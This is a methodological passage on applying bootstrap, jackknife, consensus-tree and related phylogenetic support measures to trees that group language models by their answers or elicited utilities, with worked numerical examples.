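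Researchers can build one tree from each complete run to see how much the tree depends on randomness in the answers. This adds no artificial noise, but each tree will be noisier than one built from the average of all runs. Levy Yeyati and colleagues did something similar when they recomputed the language shifts separately for each of their four runs.

Collecting more answers helps only up to a point. In Miller's example, going from one answer per question to two cuts the variance by a third, and four answers cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. The rest comes from the choice of questions. (Yax and colleagues tested this trade-off for trees by comparing more prompts with more completions per prompt.)

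When the answer is a single token, such as "A" or "B", and the provider reveals its probability, researchers can use that probability and avoid sampling noise. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, is a poor substitute. At a temperature of zero, a model that would otherwise choose "A" 51% of the time always chooses it, and one that would choose it 49% of the time never does, so two nearly identical models differ completely on that item.

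### Trees built from elicited utilities

Some studies compare models by the preferences their choices imply. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked models which of two they preferred. They usually collected ten answers per prompt and presented each pair in both orders. They then used the choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more a model tends to prefer that outcome.

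They used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of outcome x as a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability that a language model prefers x to y is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Fitting this to a model's choices gives 500 mean utilities. Mazeika and colleagues compared models by the cosine similarity of these lists, which is 1 when they are proportional. One minus the similarity can serve as a distance for a tree.

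Resampling the comparisons doesn't test how much the tree depends on the choice of outcomes, because the many comparisons all concern the same few outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeats this kind of elicitation, fits each model separately in each domain, and the median fit uses about 9,100 forced-choice comparisons among 136 to 168 outcomes. Each outcome therefore appears in more than 100 comparisons on average, so every replicate will contain practically the same outcomes. With enough comparisons, the support for most groups will approach 0% or 100%, even if a different set of 150 outcomes would have produced a different tree.

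*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) measures the effect of a similar overlap. It ranks language models by comparing research proposals in 200 sets of four, which gives six pairs per set. Resampling whole sets gave confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling the 1,200 pairs. The most common ranking was the same either way and appeared in all 10,000 replicates that resampled sets, so the extra uncertainty didn't affect the main result. The gap could be larger for elicited utilities, where each outcome is in many more comparisons.

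Another problem with resampling the comparisons in *Utility Engineering* is that they are not an independent sample. Asking about all 124,750 pairs of the 500 outcomes would have been expensive, so Mazeika and colleagues started with a random set of pairs and let an algorithm choose the rest. The algorithm favored pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons so far. Because later comparisons depend on earlier answers, two models may get different pairs, and researchers can't always use the same draw of comparisons for every model.

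They can resample the outcomes instead:

1. Draw N outcomes with replacement from the N outcomes, and use this draw for all models. Let $w_x$ be the number of copies of outcome x.
2. For each model, keep the comparisons in which both outcomes are in the draw. Give a comparison between x and y the weight $w_x w_y$.
3. Refit the utilities of each model.
4. Count the utility of x $w_x$ times, subtract the mean, compute the distances and build the tree.

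Step 2 uses a product because each copy of x can be paired with each copy of y. If x appears twice and y three times, there are six pairs. Two copies of the same outcome need no comparison. They have the same utility, so the Thurstonian model would give each a 50% chance of winning whatever that utility is, and the result would add no information to the fit.

Refitting the utilities on each draw makes them noisier, because only about 40% of the compared pairs have both outcomes in a given draw and the fit rests on fewer distinct comparisons. The remaining comparisons may even split into sets that share no outcomes, and then the utilities in one set can't be compared with those in another. A simpler version draws outcomes but keeps their original utilities and recomputes only the distances. This avoids the extra noise but ignores how each utility depends on the other outcomes in the fit. The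 choice between the two versions matters little if they give similar support. If refitting gives much lower support, the reason may be that it uses fewer distinct comparisons.

Related outcomes should stay together when resampled, just as paraphrases should. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* includes series of outcomes that differ only in how many members of a religion, animal species or country are saved, and each such series belongs in one block.

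If researchers do resample comparisons, they should also keep the two orders of a pair together. Mazeika and colleagues found that models without a clear preference often choose the same letter in both orders. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging over both orders correctly treats this as indifference, but if a replicate contains more presentations in one order than the other, the model's habit of picking one letter looks like a preference for one of the outcomes.

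A large number of answers can come from only a few options. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a procedure that presents every pair of options in every prompt variant, several times in each order. With 50 options, five variants and ten repetitions, this would produce 122,500 answers per model, all about the same 50 options.

### Whether a fixed questionnaire is a sample

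Item resampling is easiest to justify if the items could have been different. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of questions, so that researchers can use the results to learn about an underlying skill. Felsenstein asked biologists to imagine a similar pool of characters. In some studies of language models, the pool is fairly concrete. Yax and colleagues, for example, could have cut many more prompts from the same kinds of text.

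Levy Yeyati and colleagues reject this interpretation for the Political Compass because it is a fixed set of statements, not a random sample of political questions. They still resample the items 10,000 times, but say the intervals measure only how sensitive the results are to which statements the questionnaire includes. A wide interval can indicate that a result depends on a few statements. Five of the 18 items on the economic axis accounted for 57% of the total absolute contribution to the differences between Spanish and English.

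Their caution is reasonable. People who write a questionnaire usually try to cover the main issues without repeating themselves. A bootstrap replicate of 18 items leaves out about six of them and repeats others, so it may miss an issue that any sensible questionnaire would include. Support could then underestimate how often a grouping would appear with other well-balanced questionnaires. It could also overestimate this, since one author's items may share a style or a blind spot that another author's would not. If researchers care only about the Political Compass itself, its items are not a source of uncertainty, and only the answers can vary.

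The reason to imagine a population of questions is that claims about developers usually extend beyond the questionnaire. Someone who concludes that a company's models have a common character expects them to resemble each other on questions nobody has asked yet. That conclusion requires an assumption about how the old questions relate to the new ones. Support is easier to defend as a measure of sensitivity, but that interpretation doesn't supply the assumption.

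Both views use the same calculation but differ on what researchers may conclude from it. If researchers drew the prompts by a documented random procedure, they can reasonably treat the support as evidence about other prompts from the same source. For a questionnaire written by hand, the narrower interpretation is safer, and a second questionnaire is a better test of whether the result generalizes. Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran such a test with a political questionnaire from IDRlabs. On the Political Compass, GPT-3.5 had moved to the economic right in Spanish and Mistral Large to the left, with both intervals excluding zero. On the IDRlabs questionnaire, Mistral Large again moved left, but GPT-3.5 did not shift.

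## Jackknife tests: leaving out items, topics or models

Each jackknife replicate leaves out part of the answer table and duplicates nothing. Leaving out one item at a time reveals almost nothing about whether a branch is secure, but leaving out half the items gives support values close to the bootstrap's.

### Leaving out one item

The original jackknife leaves out one item at a time. According to the statistics course notes *Section 4.5*, Quenouille developed it in 1949 to reduce bias, and Tukey extended it in 1958 to estimate variance. Let $\hat\theta$ be a quantity computed from all n items and $\hat\theta_{(i)}$ the same quantity without item i. Each item then has a pseudovalue:

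$$\theta_i^* = n\hat\theta - (n-1)\hat\theta_{(i)}$$

The mean of the pseudovalues is the jackknife estimate, and their standard deviation divided by √n is its standard error. One deletion changes the result very little, so each pseudovalue multiplies that change by n − 1.

The jackknife works for distances. Mueller and Ayala (1982), in *Estimation and interpretation of genetic distance in empirical studies*, applied it to a genetic distance by leaving out one gene locus at a time. In the three-model example, A1 is 0.21 from B1 and 0.17 from A2, a gap of 0.04. Leaving out one of the 13 items on which only B1 differs reduces the gap to 3/99, so the pseudovalue is 100 × 0.04 − 99 × 3/99 = 1. It is −1 for each of the nine items on which only A2 differs, and 0 for each of the other 78. The estimate, the mean of the pseudovalues, is 0.04, with a standard error of 0.047, the same as the bootstrap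 gives. The gap is smaller than its standard error, which suggests that the pairing of A1 and A2 is insecure.

Leaving out single items does not reveal the uncertainty in the branching, however. Average linkage merges A1 with A2 after all 100 deletions, although the pair's bootstrap support is only about 0.70. After any single deletion, B1 is still the only model to differ from the other two on at least 12 items, compared with at most 9 for A2 and 8 for A1. Leaving out three items doesn't change the merge either, in any of the 161,700 possible combinations, because it takes four deletions to produce even a tie.

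Almost every deletion changes the distances a little, but the tree keeps the same shape until the changes pass a threshold, and then it switches to another arrangement. If a tree scores 1 when it contains the pair and 0 when it doesn't, every pseudovalue in the example is 100 − 99 = 1, and the standard error is zero. If B1 had stood alone on only 10 items, the formula would have failed in the opposite way. Deleting any one of those items would have produced a tie, which scores 0 under the strict rule, so each of the 10 would have had a pseudovalue of 100. The jackknife estimate of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 would then have been 10.9.

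For a simple average, Felsenstein gives the variance among delete-one estimates as only n²/(n − 1)³ times the variance among bootstrap estimates, or about 1% for 100 items. Researchers can correct for this in an average by multiplying the spread by ten, but they can't do that with a set of trees. In the example, leaving out one of B1's 13 items shortens the branch above A1 and A2 from 0.0225 to about 0.018. A change ten times as large would make the length negative, and Felsenstein saw no obvious way to continue once a branch reaches zero length.

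### Leaving out half of the items

Felsenstein's alternative was to leave out a random half of the characters in each replicate. He later added this option to his software. In the *SEQBOOT* manual, Felsenstein (1993) credits the method to Wu and expects its variation to be very similar to the bootstrap's.

The reason is easiest to see for an average. Let s² be the variance between items and p the share that researchers leave out. An average over the remaining (1 − p)n items would normally have a variance of s²/((1 − p)n). Drawing without replacement multiplies this by p, since replicates that omitted nothing would all be identical. The result is

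$$\frac{s^2}{n}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The bootstrap variance is about s²/n, so the two match when p is one half.

Felsenstein later compared the methods on data from 14 mammals, mostly primates, in his lecture slides, *Bootstraps and testing trees* (2016). Each tree had 11 internal branches. Bootstrap support ranged from 35% to 100% and averaged 74%, while delete-half support ranged from 32% to 100% and averaged 75%.

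In the three-model example, researchers could toss a fair coin for each item to decide whether to keep it. The three counts are then independent, and A1 and A2 form a pair with probability

$$\sum_b P(N_B=b)\,P(N_2<b)\,P(N_1<b)$$

where $N_B$, $N_2$ and $N_1$ are binomial counts out of 13, 9 and 8. This comes to 0.66, slightly below the bootstrap's 0.70. The difference comes from ties, which are about twice as common (15% of replicates against 7%) because the counts are smaller. With partial credit for ties, both methods give 0.73. Breaking ties by row order therefore does more damage here. The program described in the later manual, Felsenstein (2004), in *SEQBOOT*, guards against this by shuffling the species in every new data set.

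### Leaving out 37% of the items

In *Parsimony jackknifing outperforms neighbor-joining*, Farris, Albert and colleagues (1996) wanted a fast way to screen out poorly supported groups. Soltis and Soltis report that Farris's team considered 50% deletion too severe. The team instead deleted each character independently with probability 1/e, or about 0.37. Goloboff, Farris and colleagues (2003) explain in *Improvements to resampling measures of group support* that the team chose this probability to make the results more comparable with the bootstrap's. A bootstrap replicate omits about the same share of items.

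The choice is still disputed. Müller (2005), in *The efficiency of different search strategies in estimating parsimony jackknife, bootstrap, and Bremer support*, contrasts this proposal with Felsenstein's finding that 50% deletion is at least sometimes closer to the bootstrap. Two small cases show how both can be right. One is the pair in the three-model example, where many items conflict. The other is the example in the bootstrapping section, where A1 and A2 agree on all 100 items and B1 differs from them on two.

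| Method | Variance of an average, relative to the bootstrap | Pair with conflicting items, ties count against it | Same pair, partial credit for ties | Pair with two items for it and none against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delete 1/e | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Delete half | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Bootstrap | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

When no items conflict with a group, the group disappears only from replicates that omit every item supporting it, so its support depends on how likely each item is to be omitted. This probability is nearly the same in the 1/e jackknife as in the bootstrap, so the two methods give nearly the same support. Half deletion gives less support. Three uncontradicted items are enough for 95% support in a bootstrap but give only 87.5% with half deletion, which needs five to pass 95%. When items conflict, the group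 survives in a replicate if the items for it outnumber those against it, so its support also depends on how much these counts vary between replicates. The 1/e jackknife produces too little variation, which makes the group look more secure than it does in the bootstrap.

Models answer many items in conflicting ways, so half deletion is usually the better substitute for the bootstrap in a behavioral tree. Researchers should report the share they delete, because software defaults differ. TreeSearch's *Jackknife resampling*, a function for the programming language R, keeps two-thirds of the characters by default, which gives an average only half the variance it would have under the bootstrap.

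### Duplicated items

The bootstrap and the half-deletion jackknife both reweight the items. Bootstrap weights have a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1. Half deletion gives each item a weight of 0 or 1. Doubling these weights to 0 or 2 gives them a mean and variance of 1 as well, and doesn't change any distance measured as a share of items. The main difference is that a bootstrap replicate can count an item several times, while a jackknife replicate counts it at most once. About 8% of items appear three or more times in a bootstrap replicate, so an unusual item can occasionally have a large effect on the tree.

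Drawing half of the outcomes without replacement can be convenient when duplicates complicate the analysis, as they do with elicited utilities, because researchers don't need rules for comparing an outcome with its own copy. But only about a quarter of the compared pairs have both outcomes in the replicate, against about 40% with the bootstrap, so the refitted utilities will be noisier.

Items with unequal weights can bias both the 1/e jackknife and the bootstrap. Suppose one item counts ten times as much as the others and isolates B1, while ten ordinary items isolate A2. The evidence for pairing A1 with A2 is then as strong as the evidence for pairing A1 with B1. Goloboff and colleagues analyzed this kind of conflict. The 1/e jackknife keeps the heavy item about 63% of the time, and when it does, it nearly always pairs A1 with A2. The bootstrap slightly favors the ten ordinary items, which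 prevail in 52% of replicates. Half deletion treats the two sides equally, but Goloboff and colleagues consider it a very strong disturbance that only extremely well-supported groups survive. They propose duplicating or deleting each item with equal probability.

Neither method can detect copies that were already in the table. When Goloboff and colleagues included ten copies of every column in a small table of random zeros and ones, bootstrap support for its two groups rose from 0.47 and 0.45 to 0.97 and 0.93. A delete-half jackknife has the same weakness, because it removes all ten copies of an item only about once in 1,000 times. Felsenstein considered drawing fewer characters when they are correlated, for example 30 from a set of 50 that carries as much information as 30 independent ones, but noted that nobody can know the right number in advance. The remedy, as with the bootstrap, is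 to keep related items in one block.

### Leaving out a topic

Besides deleting items at random, researchers can leave out one whole topic at a time to find out whether a developer grouping depends on it. Suppose the 100 items in the three-model example cover five topics with 20 items each. B1's lead is the number of items on which it alone differs from the other two models, minus the larger of the other two models' counts. With all the topics included, the lead is 13 − 9 = 4.

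| Topic | B1 alone | A2 alone | A1 alone | B1's lead without the topic | Pair without the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that models often refuse | 8 | 1 | 1 | −3 | A1–B1 |
| Politics | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | A1–A2 |
| Money | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | A1–A2 |
| Etiquette | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | A1–A2 |
| Travel | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | A1–A2 |

The developer grouping here depends only on refusals. Without them, A2 differs from the other models most often, and average linkage merges A1 with B1. The first developer's models may still share a refusal policy, which could be what a safety researcher wants to know. But the tree isn't evidence that they also resemble each other on politics or money.

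Leaving out a topic also makes the table smaller, which alone can change a tree. Researchers can check for this by repeatedly leaving out the same number of random items. In the example, leaving out 20 random items breaks or ties the pair roughly one time in ten, but it hardly ever puts B1 three items behind. The refusal items therefore have a much larger effect than 20 random items usually do.

If two topics each support the same grouping, leaving out either one may not change the tree. For example, a questionnaire might have separate topics for drugs and weapons, and one developer's models might refuse both kinds of request. Researchers should leave out such topics together. With five topics, they can also leave out each of the ten possible pairs. Building a tree from one topic at a time shows which topics produce the grouping on their own.

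### Leaving out a model

Goloboff and colleagues point out that a group can be stable when biologists add characters but very unstable when they add species. The same can happen with language models, so researchers can also leave out one model at a time and check whether the grouping of the others changes. The most interesting models to leave out are those that may connect two families, such as a distilled model, which learned from another model's outputs, or a merged model, which combines the weights of two others.

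Suppose the table also includes M, a merger of A1 and B1. M gives the same answer as A1 and B1 where they agree. On the 21 items where they differ, it matches A1 on 11 and B1 on 10, so it is 0.10 from A1 and 0.11 from B1. Suppose it is 0.19 from A2. Average linkage first merges A1 with M. The mean distance from this cluster is (0.21 + 0.11)/2 = 0.16 to B1 and (0.17 + 0.19)/2 = 0.18 to A2, so B1 joins next. The first developer's models, A1 and A2, no longer form a group. Leaving out M makes them a pair again, but leaving out any of the other three models doesn't rearrange the rest.

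Removing M changes the averages that decide which clusters merge, but not the distances among the other models. Neighbor joining handles this example better, because with all four models it puts A1 and A2 on one side of the tree and B1 and M on the other. In other cases, removing a model can still change how neighbor joining groups the rest, since its score for each pair includes the distances to every other model.

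After leaving out a model and rebuilding the tree, researchers should remove that model from the original tree before comparing the two. Otherwise they may mistake the model's absence for a regrouping. If they had dropped every item that any model refused, they should also start again from the answer table, because leaving out a model that refuses often may bring many items back. Several versions of one model can hide each other's influence, just as related topics can, so it is worth leaving them out together.

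### Reporting influential topics and models

In the topic example, the pair survives four of the five deletions, but this doesn't give it a support of 80%. If the researcher had split each of the four harmless topics in two, the pair would have survived eight of nine deletions, or 89%, with the same answers. The procedure also isn't random. It leaves out each topic once, so repeating it on the same table gives the same result.

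A percentage would be just as arbitrary for models, because adding dozens of unrelated models to the table would raise the share of harmless deletions without making the grouping by developer more secure. Drawing models with replacement would not help, since two copies of a model would have identical answers and always form a group.

Researchers should therefore list the topics and models whose removal changes a grouping, and describe each change. For the examples here, the list would include the often-refused requests, because A1 joins B1 without them, and the merged model M, because A1 joins A2 without it. Researchers should also report the change in the margin, such as B1's lead falling from 4 to −3, because removing a topic can bring a group close to breaking up without changing the tree.

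## Consensus trees and what they leave out

A bootstrap with 1,000 replicates produces 1,000 trees, too many to print. Researchers can instead print the tree built from the full answer table, with each group's support next to its branch, or build a consensus tree from the groups that recur across the replicates. The two trees can differ because a group may be common in the replicates but missing from the full-table tree.

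### Three rules applied to the same replicates

Suppose a table has six models: A1, A2 and A3 from one developer, B1 and B2 from another, and C1 from a third. Average linkage gives these trees in five replicates, with each inner pair of brackets enclosing one group:

| Replicate | Tree |
|---|---|
| 1 | ((((A1, A2), A3), (B1, B2)), C1) |
| 2 | ((A1, (A2, A3)), ((B1, B2), C1)) |
| 3 | ((((A1, A3), A2), C1), (B1, B2)) |
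| 4 | ((A1, A2), (A3, ((B1, B2), C1))) |
| 5 | (((A1, A2), (B1, B2)), (A3, C1)) |

A strict consensus tree contains only the groups found in every replicate. A majority-rule tree contains those found in more than half. An extended majority-rule tree starts with the majority groups, and the remaining groups are added from most to least common, skipping any that conflict with a group already on the tree.

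| Group | Replicates | Support | Strict | Majority | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1, B2 | all | 100% | yes | yes | yes |
| A1, A2, A3 | 1, 2, 3 | 60% | no | yes | yes |
| A1, A2 | 1, 4, 5 | 60% | no | yes | yes |
| B1, B2, C1 | 2, 4 | 40% | no | no | yes |
| Seven other groups | one each | 20% | no | no | no |

The strict tree is (A1, A2, A3, (B1, B2), C1), the majority tree is (((A1, A2), A3), (B1, B2), C1), and the extended tree is (((A1, A2), A3), ((B1, B2), C1)).

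Felsenstein (2004), in *CONSENSE*, the manual for his consensus program, treats the strict and majority rules as members of one family that differ only in the share of trees in which a group must appear. *Phylogenetic Consensus Trees*, a set of lecture slides from the CPM 2024 Summer School, credits the extended majority rule, which it calls greedy consensus, to Felsenstein in 1993.

The strict rule is a poor fit for the bootstrap because, unlike the majority rule, it gets harder to satisfy as researchers add replicates. A group with a true support of 99.9% has only about a 37% chance of appearing in all of 1,000 replicates.

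The extended rule has the opposite weakness, since it can draw a weak group with the same kind of line as a strong one. In the example, C1 is next to the second developer's models because of only two replicates. If replicate 2 had put C1 next to the first developer's models, the extended tree would have done so too, while the majority tree would have stayed the same. Anyone who prints an extended tree should therefore label every branch with its support.

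### Why the majority groups always fit together

Two groups fit on the same rooted tree if one contains the other or if they share no models. If they overlap in any other way, as {A1, A2} and {A2, A3} do, no tree can contain both.

If two groups each appear in more than half of the replicates, at least one replicate must contain both, because their counts add up to more than the number of replicates. That replicate is a tree, so the two groups can't conflict, meaning they are either nested or separate. In the example, {A1, A2, A3} and {A1, A2} each appear in three of the five trees, and replicate 1 contains both. The same argument holds for every pair of majority groups, so they can all be drawn in a single tree. The argument fails at exactly half, because two conflicting groups could each have 50% support.

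The argument covers only two groups at a time. Three groups with 60% support each may never all occur in the same replicate, but if each has more than two-thirds support, at least one replicate must contain all three. A consensus tree can therefore differ from every tree that went into it. The extended tree in the example has four groups, and each of the five replicates lacks at least one of them.

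The majority tree doesn't match any replicate either, because three branches meet at its root, which never happens with average linkage. Such an unresolved node means only that no further grouping passed the threshold, not that C1 is equally similar to both developers' models. The node looks the same whether the replicates were split evenly between two alternatives or scattered over many.

### How one unstable model breaks up a large group

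Suppose a tree of 30 models includes six from one developer, F1 to F6. F1 to F5 stay together in every replicate. F6 pairs with F1 in half of the replicates and with another developer's model, G, in the other half.

All six models form a group in only half of the replicates. In that half, F6 is placed among F1 to F5, so those five form a group of their own only in the other half. Neither group is in more than half of the trees, so the majority tree shows neither, even though F1 to F5 never separate. Smaller groups that contain F1 but not F6 lose support too, as do groups of G's relatives.

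Biologists call a species whose position changes between resampled trees a rogue taxon. *An Evolving View of Phylogenetic Support* (Simon, 2020) describes how one rogue taxon can lower support in the part of the tree where it moves around. *Assessing phylogenetic confidence at pandemic scales* (De Maio, Ly-Trong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few can substantially lower the support of many branches throughout a tree.

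*Identifying and addressing methodological incongruence in phylogenomics* explains the leaf stability index, which is one way to find the unstable model. Any three models can be paired in three ways. For each set of three that includes a given model, the index subtracts the support for the second most common pairing from the support for the most common one, then averages these differences. For F6, F1 and G the difference is zero, because F6 pairs with F1 half the time and with G half the time.

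The positions a model takes across the replicate trees also matter. *Phylo-Movies* (2026) presents software that animates these trees, so researchers can see whether a species moves all over the tree or alternates between a few positions. A language model that alternates between two families may have learned from both, for example through distillation. One that lands almost anywhere may have too few usable answers.

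Researchers can delete the unstable model from the finished trees and count the groups again. With F6 deleted, the group F1 to F5 has 100% support. Leaving F6 out of the answer table is different because it can also change how the other models merge. The program RogueNaRok automates the search for unstable members. *A Molecular Phylogeny for Yponomeutoidea*, a study of moths, describes how the program removes one species at a time, choosing the one whose removal most improves a score that weighs higher support against lost groups.

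However, deleting models until the support looks good is risky. *Identifying and addressing methodological incongruence in phylogenomics* warns that it can favor wrong trees with high support, because it removes the uncertainty that low support would have shown. It also changes the claim about a developer grouping, which now covers five models instead of six. Researchers who do this should name the deleted model and give the support with and without it.

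### The transfer bootstrap

Ordinary support counts a group as absent if a single model is out of place. Lemoine, Domelevo Entfellner and colleagues (2018), in *Renewing Felsenstein's phylogenetic bootstrap in the era of big data*, proposed giving partial credit instead. For each branch of a replicate tree, they count how many models would have to switch sides for the branch to separate the group from everything else. The smallest of these counts is the transfer index, φ, which is 0 if the replicate contains the group. The transfer support of a group G over B replicates is

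$$\mathrm{TBE}(G) = 1 - \frac{1}{p-1}\cdot\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\varphi(G,\mathcal{T}_b)$$

where p is the number of models in the group, or the number outside it if that is smaller.

The index is divided by p − 1 because it can't be larger than that. Every tree has a branch that leads to a single member of the group, and moving the other p − 1 members to its side restores the group. The position of the root doesn't matter, since a branch counts as a match if it divides the models in the same way.

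In the F1–F6 example, one model has to move in half of the replicates and none in the rest. The average index is 0.5, so the transfer support is 1 − 0.5/5 = 90%, compared with an ordinary support of 50%. For a group of two models, p − 1 is 1 and the index can only be 0 or 1, so the two measures are equal.

| Group | What happens in the replicates | Ordinary support | Transfer support |
|---|---|---|---|
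| Six models | One leaves in half of them | 50% | 90% |
| Six models | Three leave in half of them, and three stay together | 50% | 70% |
| Six models | One leaves in all of them | 0% | 80% |
| Two models | They separate in half of them | 50% | 50% |

Lemoine and colleagues designed transfer support for very large trees, in which some species are almost certain to be misplaced. In their tree of 9,147 HIV sequences, a group of 3,559 had an ordinary support of 3% and a transfer support of 99%. The group contained all the sequences of subtype B and two others that were probably recombinants (mixtures of different strains). They concluded that both values were probably right, because the group was nearly but not exactly correct.

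The calculation needs only the finished trees, so it also works with distance methods. *In Silico Karyotyping of Chromosomally Polymorphic Malaria Mosquitoes* applied it to a neighbor-joining tree of 1,347 mosquitoes.

### The objection to partial credit

A group can have high transfer support even if that exact group never appears in the replicates. In the third row of the table, the six models don't form a group in any replicate, yet their transfer support is 80%. Lemoine and colleagues found a real case among mammals, where a group of insectivores had 0% ordinary support and 78% transfer support. A bat had ended up in that group, and it had to move in 965 of 1,000 replicates.

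Lemoine and colleagues interpret transfer support as the extent to which identical or similar branches would recur in new data, not as the probability that a group is correct or the confidence level of a test. Counting similar branches matters when the group is a developer's six models. If one of them regularly groups with a competitor's models, the claim that all six belong together is wrong, however close the other five are.

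Transfer support is also hard to compare between groups of different sizes. If one model leaves its group in half of the replicates, transfer support is 75% for a group of three but 90% for a group of six. Adding near-copies of a member raises the group's support further. If the developer of F1 to F6 had released ten more versions of F2 that always stayed with the family, the group would have 16 members and a transfer support of about 97%, although F6 would be as unstable as before. Nick Goldman pointed out to Simon that adding many closely related species raises transfer support across the whole tree.

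High transfer support is unlikely to come from chance alone. Dávila Felipe, Domelevo Entfellner and colleagues (2019), in *Distribution and asymptotic behavior of the phylogenetic transfer distance*, proved that transfer support approaches zero for random trees as they grow. Trees of language models are often small, so some support will arise by chance. For example, a six-model group gets 20% support from a branch that unites any two of its members and no other models. But Lemoine and colleagues' simulations suggest that even with 16 species, random trees very rarely give more than 50%.

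Transfer support is most useful for explaining low ordinary support. If ordinary support is low but transfer support is high, a few models are moving in or out of the group across resampled trees, and researchers can list them by how often they move. If both are low, the resampled trees generally don't contain even a close match to the group. The claim that a developer's models form a group should still rest on ordinary support.

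### How often two models share a cluster

Sometimes so many models are hard to place that no single tree summarizes the replicates well. Researchers can then cut each replicate tree into a fixed number of clusters and tabulate how often each pair of models shares a cluster. Monti and colleagues proposed this kind of table in 2003, under the name consensus clustering, to find groups in gene-expression data. If some replicates leave out models, researchers have to divide each pair's count by the number of replicates that include both.

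Cutting the five example trees at the root, which gives two clusters per tree, produces this table:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 100% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| A2 | 100% | – | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| A3 | 60% | 60% | – | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| B1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | – | 100% | 40% |
| B2 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% | – | 40% |
| C1 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 40% | – |

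The extended consensus tree put C1 next to B1 and B2, but C1 shared a cluster with A3 more often than with either of them. The tree does not show this because C1 and A3 were in a different group each time: once as a pair, once with A1 and A2, and once with B1 and B2. Each of those groups had only 20% support.

The table's values depend on the number of clusters. With only two, even models from different developers often share one, as A1 and B1 do here. The table also describes only pairs, so if every pair in a family shares a cluster in 60% of replicates, it doesn't show whether the whole family was together in any of them.

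### Split networks

A split network can show conflicting groups in one drawing. Suppose X1 and X2 come from one developer and Y1 and Y2 from another. A branch separates the X models from the Y models in 55% of the replicates, and X1 and Y2 from X2 and Y1 in 40%. A tree can show only one of these splits. The network is a rectangle with one model attached at each corner. Each pair of parallel sides represents one split, and the length of those sides is proportional to the split's support, so the rectangle is long and thin when one split dominates and square when the two are equally common.

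The drawing can become unreadable with many models, so researchers include only splits whose support is above some threshold. If each included split appears in more than a third of the replicates, the counts for any three add up to more than the number of replicates. At least two of the three must then appear in the same replicate, which means those two don't conflict. Because three splits can never all conflict with one another, the drawing may contain flat boxes but no cubes.

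Researchers can also draw a network directly from the distances, without any replicates. Simon describes how the program SplitsTree made such drawings widely available. In this network, a box shows that the distances from the original answer table don't fit a tree. Suppose that models pair by developer on most topics but in another way on politics. With enough items from each topic, nearly every replicate will give the stronger pairing, so the network of replicates will look like a tree, but the network of distances will still contain a box.

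### The four-point condition

A simple test shows whether the distances between four models fit a tree. The models can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and the test adds the distances within the pairs for each way. The distances fit a tree if the two largest sums are equal. In a tree that separates X1 and X2 from Y1 and Y2, the paths within these pairs don't use the middle branch. In the other two pairings, both paths cross that branch, so each sum is larger by twice the branch's length.

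In the neighbor-joining example at the start, with the eccentric models X2 and Y2, the sums were

- X1–X2 plus Y1–Y2: 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50
- X1–Y1 plus X2–Y2: 0.13 + 0.43 = 0.56
- X1–Y2 plus X2–Y1: 0.28 + 0.28 = 0.56

The two largest sums are equal, and half their difference from the smallest is 0.03, the length of the branch between the developers. If X1–Y2 and X2–Y1 had each been 0.26, the last sum would have been 0.52 and no tree would fit. A network would still fit all six distances exactly, with a box whose sides are 0.03 and 0.02. The shorter side is half the difference between the two largest sums, which is called the four-point defect.

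Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, calculated this defect for 32 models that had answered the same 10,000 prompts. To get the distance between two models, they converted each answer to a vector and averaged the distances between the two models' vectors over all the prompts. They then divided each defect by the diameter, the largest distance between any two models. The mean was 0.015, which suggests that the distances fit a tree closely on average, but the maximum was 0.125. A second measure, based on the individual tokens in each answer, gave the same mean and a maximum of 0.155, but Qiao and colleagues treat that result as only descriptive because the measure is not guaranteed to be a true distance.

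The mean can hide a serious local conflict because most sets of four models don't involve it. With 32 models there are 35,960 such sets, and 435 of them (1.2%) contain a given pair. If all 435 had a defect of 0.12 and the rest had none, the mean would be only 0.0015.

Dividing by the diameter also makes defects look small. The diameter was 111.8 in the units of their vectors, so the largest defect was about 14, about twice the distance of 6.8 between the two most similar models. A model far from all the others can make defects look even smaller. If all its distances grow by the same amount, so do the three sums, because each includes that model once. The defect stays the same, but the diameter may increase. GPT-2, released in 2019, was on average 88.5 away from the other models, so it may have made the rest of the data look more tree-like than it was.

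For a developer grouping, a better comparison is between the defect and the length of the branch that separates the developer's models from the others. In the four-model example, a defect of 0.02 is less than 5% of the largest distance, 0.43, but two-thirds of the 0.03 that separates the developers. A low defect also doesn't show that groups exist. If all the models were equally far apart, the three sums would always be equal and every defect would be zero, but the correct tree would be a star with no groups.

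## What a support value does and does not show

In the three-model example, A1 and A2 form a pair in 70% of the bootstrap replicates. This is evidence about whether they would still pair up if the models answered every item in the pool behind the questionnaire. It is not evidence that they pair up because the same developer made them. Calling the pair "real" could mean either claim, so 70% is not simply the chance that the pair is real. As Soltis and Soltis point out, Felsenstein meant the bootstrap to measure whether new characters from the same pool would give the same tree, which may or may not be the true one.

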